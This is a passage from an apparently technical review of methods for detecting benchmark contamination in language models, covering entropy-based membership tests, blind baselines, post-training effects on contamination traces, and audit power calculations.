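| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Clotho | 0.524 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |

On LibriSpeech, metadata alone separated the two splits perfectly. The membership scores also correlated at 0.78 with the acoustic classifier's scores, so the test was probably detecting much of the same difference between the splits. On GigaSpeech, the membership test beat every blind baseline. This could be a sign of memorisation, but the model might also respond to differences that the simple classifiers missed.

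Another experiment used recordings from the training splits of two datasets, so all of them were members. The membership test still told the two groups apart, with an AUC of 1.0 for pairs such as Clotho and SPGISpeech, because it was separating recordings by dataset.

Text has the same problem. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained a classifier on the text alone. Its AUC was about 0.95 when members and non-members came from different collections. When the researchers split one collection at random and trained a model on one half, the classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54. In later experiments, they accepted a comparison only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the classifier's AUC was at most 0.55.

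One set of reasoning problems may be much harder than another even if a blind text classifier scores near 0.5 at telling them apart, and difficulty affects entropy. Checking how often the model solved each set before reinforcement learning would reveal a difference in difficulty, and taking both sets from the same source, as with the logic puzzles, mostly avoids one.

### Problems with many right answers

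The tests can miss training exposure on programming problems. On the model that Zhang and colleagues tested in both subjects, Self-Critique's AUC was 0.75 for mathematics but 0.47 for code, while Min-kNN Distance dropped only from 0.80 to 0.69. Perplexity was worse than guessing in both, at 0.40 for mathematics and 0.36 for code. The standard error of each AUC is about 0.04, so on code Self-Critique did no better than guessing, while Min-kNN Distance clearly did better. The unseen code problems came from another model's validation data, so a blind baseline would have been useful here as well.

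The likely reason is that different programs can correctly solve the same task. To add up the even numbers in a list, for example, the model can write a loop or a one-line expression. Both pass the checker, so training rewards both. When Self-Critique prompts the model for a different solution, the model can switch from the loop to the one-line expression while using the same method. The two entropy sequences then no longer align, and a member looks like a non-member. Min-kNN Distance needs only some of its 32 samples to resemble each other, so it should work better on a model that alternates between a few forms.

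Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the result comes from one model. Tao and colleagues warned that policy collapse might look different in code, but their experiments did not include programming.

### Traces that fade, return or never form

Later training can also change the evidence that a model saw particular data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of programming problems, to the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained the contaminated and clean versions on data without test questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

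The contaminated models' advantage on the leaked benchmarks rose sharply at the point of exposure and had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. It came back after the clean fine-tuning or GRPO, at more than 2 percentage points in all but one reported case and 4 points for the smallest model. A gap of this size from a single model is weak evidence, because if two models each solve about 60% of GSM8K with independent errors, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about ±3.7 points. The stronger evidence is that the gap came back in nearly all the comparisons.

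The researchers measured accuracy, not entropy, so how an entropy test would have behaved is unknown. If the variety of answers follows the same course, an audit just after pretraining could miss the contamination. An audit after reinforcement learning could detect it but wrongly attribute it to the reinforcement-learning data, which was clean in this experiment.

GRPO also improved the contaminated models on benchmarks that had not leaked, including GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions, whereas supervised fine-tuning did not. When training on leaked questions also improves performance on similar ones, the similar questions are a poor non-member comparison set, because the model's behaviour on them has changed too.

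The form of exposure matters as well. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter model on text that included four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions. They compared its loss on these questions with its loss on unseen ones, then subtracted the gap found in a model that had trained without the questions. The average effects over five runs, in standard deviations, were:

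- 1.01 for exact copies of the questions and answers
- 0.70 for paraphrases (only 138 of the questions had an acceptable paraphrase)
- 0.44 for copies with the word order shuffled
- −0.01 for answers alone

The answer-only condition seemed to have an effect of 0.19, but the clean model had the same gap, so subtracting it left no effect. These are log-probability results, and none of the four conditions resembles RLVR, where the model sees the question and is rewarded for its own answers. Still, they show that a given test can fail to detect exposure. Similarly, the small models in Sela's experiments learned from leaked problems without their answers becoming repetitive.

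### An entropy check on a whole benchmark

Researchers also use entropy to check whether contamination affected a benchmark as a whole. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know statistics about the US population, such as the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. Their benchmark has 169 tasks, scored from 0 (no better than an uninformed guess) to 100 (indistinguishable from the survey data).

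To look for contamination, they plotted each task's score against its "question entropy" for two models, LLaMA3 8B and Phi-4. Following earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues, they assumed that a memorised question and answer should have low entropy and a high score. They found no relation between entropy and score and concluded that there was no evidence of memorisation.

If memorised tasks have low entropy and high scores, entropy and score should be negatively correlated. The appendix describes the result as the absence of a positive correlation, which is compatible with memorisation and so the wrong thing to look for. The main text reports no relation at all, which is more informative.

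A flat plot of score against entropy can only suggest that memorisation does not explain much of the variation in scores. Suppose a model had memorised 17 of the 169 tasks, and those tasks had entropy one standard deviation lower and scores one standard deviation higher than the rest. If entropy and score were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be about −0.08. With 169 tasks, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.15 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this check would usually miss memorisation of a tenth of the tasks.

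The scoring weakens the check further. LLaMA3 8B scored exactly 0 on all 33 tasks that break down drug and cigarette use by several characteristics at once, so these tasks can't be used to test whether score changes with entropy.

The check also tests for memorised questions, but a model might have learned the underlying statistics from published tables. Plečko and colleagues note that the detailed figures for three of the four datasets where models did best are available on official websites. A model trained on those tables could score well on a question even if it had never seen the wording.

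This doesn't undermine the paper's main conclusion that models know these distributions poorly, because contamination would normally raise the scores, and they were low. The same check would be much less reassuring for a benchmark on which a model did well.

### How much contamination could the audit have found?

An auditor should work out how likely the test was to find contamination, known as the audit's power, before treating a negative result as evidence that a benchmark is clean. Shihab and colleagues cite an earlier study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct, partly because many audits were too small.

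The calculation starts with the test's efficacy, e. This is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen questions' scores. The auditor has to estimate e from questions already known to be seen or unseen.

If a fraction α of the benchmark leaked, the average score over the whole benchmark shifts by α × e standard deviations. The average of m scores has a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is α × e × √m standard errors. To detect it 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shift has to be about 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486 standard errors. The smallest fraction that the audit can reliably detect is therefore

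α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m).

For a benchmark of 100 questions and a test with an efficacy of 0.5, α_min = 2.486 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.497, so about half of the questions must have leaked before the audit would reliably detect it. If 20 had leaked, the shift would be one standard error and the audit would miss the leak about 74% of the time. With 1,000 questions, α_min falls to 0.157.

AUCs can be converted into approximate efficacies by assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. For Self-Critique, this gives:

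| Benchmark | Questions | AUC | Efficacy | Smallest detectable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AIME competition, with the average AUC on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 61% |
| GSM8K, all test questions | 1,319 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 21% |
| GSM8K, the tenth with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure | 132 | 0.88 | 1.66 | 13% |

The last two rows suggest that discarding 90% of GSM8K would help an auditor, because the improvement in efficacy outweighs the loss of questions. This assumes that the remaining questions leaked at the same rate as the discarded ones.

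These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the auditor knows the average score of unseen questions exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from n unseen questions, m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 100 questions in the benchmark and 100 unseen ones, this value is 50, and the smallest detectable fraction in the worked example rises from 50% to 70%.

The formula also fails when it gives a small audit size. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose audit sizes for nine combinations of model and text that had passed their validity checks. The audits were meant to have 80% power, but their actual power was between 1% and 74%. The formula typically gave about 60% of the number of questions needed.

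Simulating the audit worked better. The procedure is:

1. Collect test scores for questions known to be seen and unseen.
2. Draw a pretend benchmark of m questions from them, with a chosen fraction seen.
3. Run the exact statistical test that the audit will use.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the test detects contamination.
5. Increase m until it does so at least 80% of the time, then confirm the size on scores that played no part in choosing it.

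In eight of the nine combinations, the audits planned this way had power between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, no audit size was adequate in the simulation. The formula gave 22 questions for that combination, and an audit of that size detected the contamination about 1% of the time.

These experiments used log-probability tests on models with at most 410 million parameters, after further pretraining. An auditor would have to measure the efficacy again for an entropy test on a model trained with reinforcement learning. The calculation also assumes that training a model on some questions does not change its behaviour on the others. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because it also narrows the model's answers to unseen problems, so the auditor has to score the unseen questions on the finished model rather than an earlier version.

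Outsiders auditing a closed model usually don't know of any questions that are in its training data, so they can't estimate the efficacy. They can still report what a negative result would rule out at different assumed efficacies. For a 100-question benchmark, the smallest detectable fraction of leaked questions would be 25% at an efficacy of 1 and 99.5% at an efficacy of 0.25. At the lower efficacy, the audit could miss the contamination even if nearly every question had leaked.
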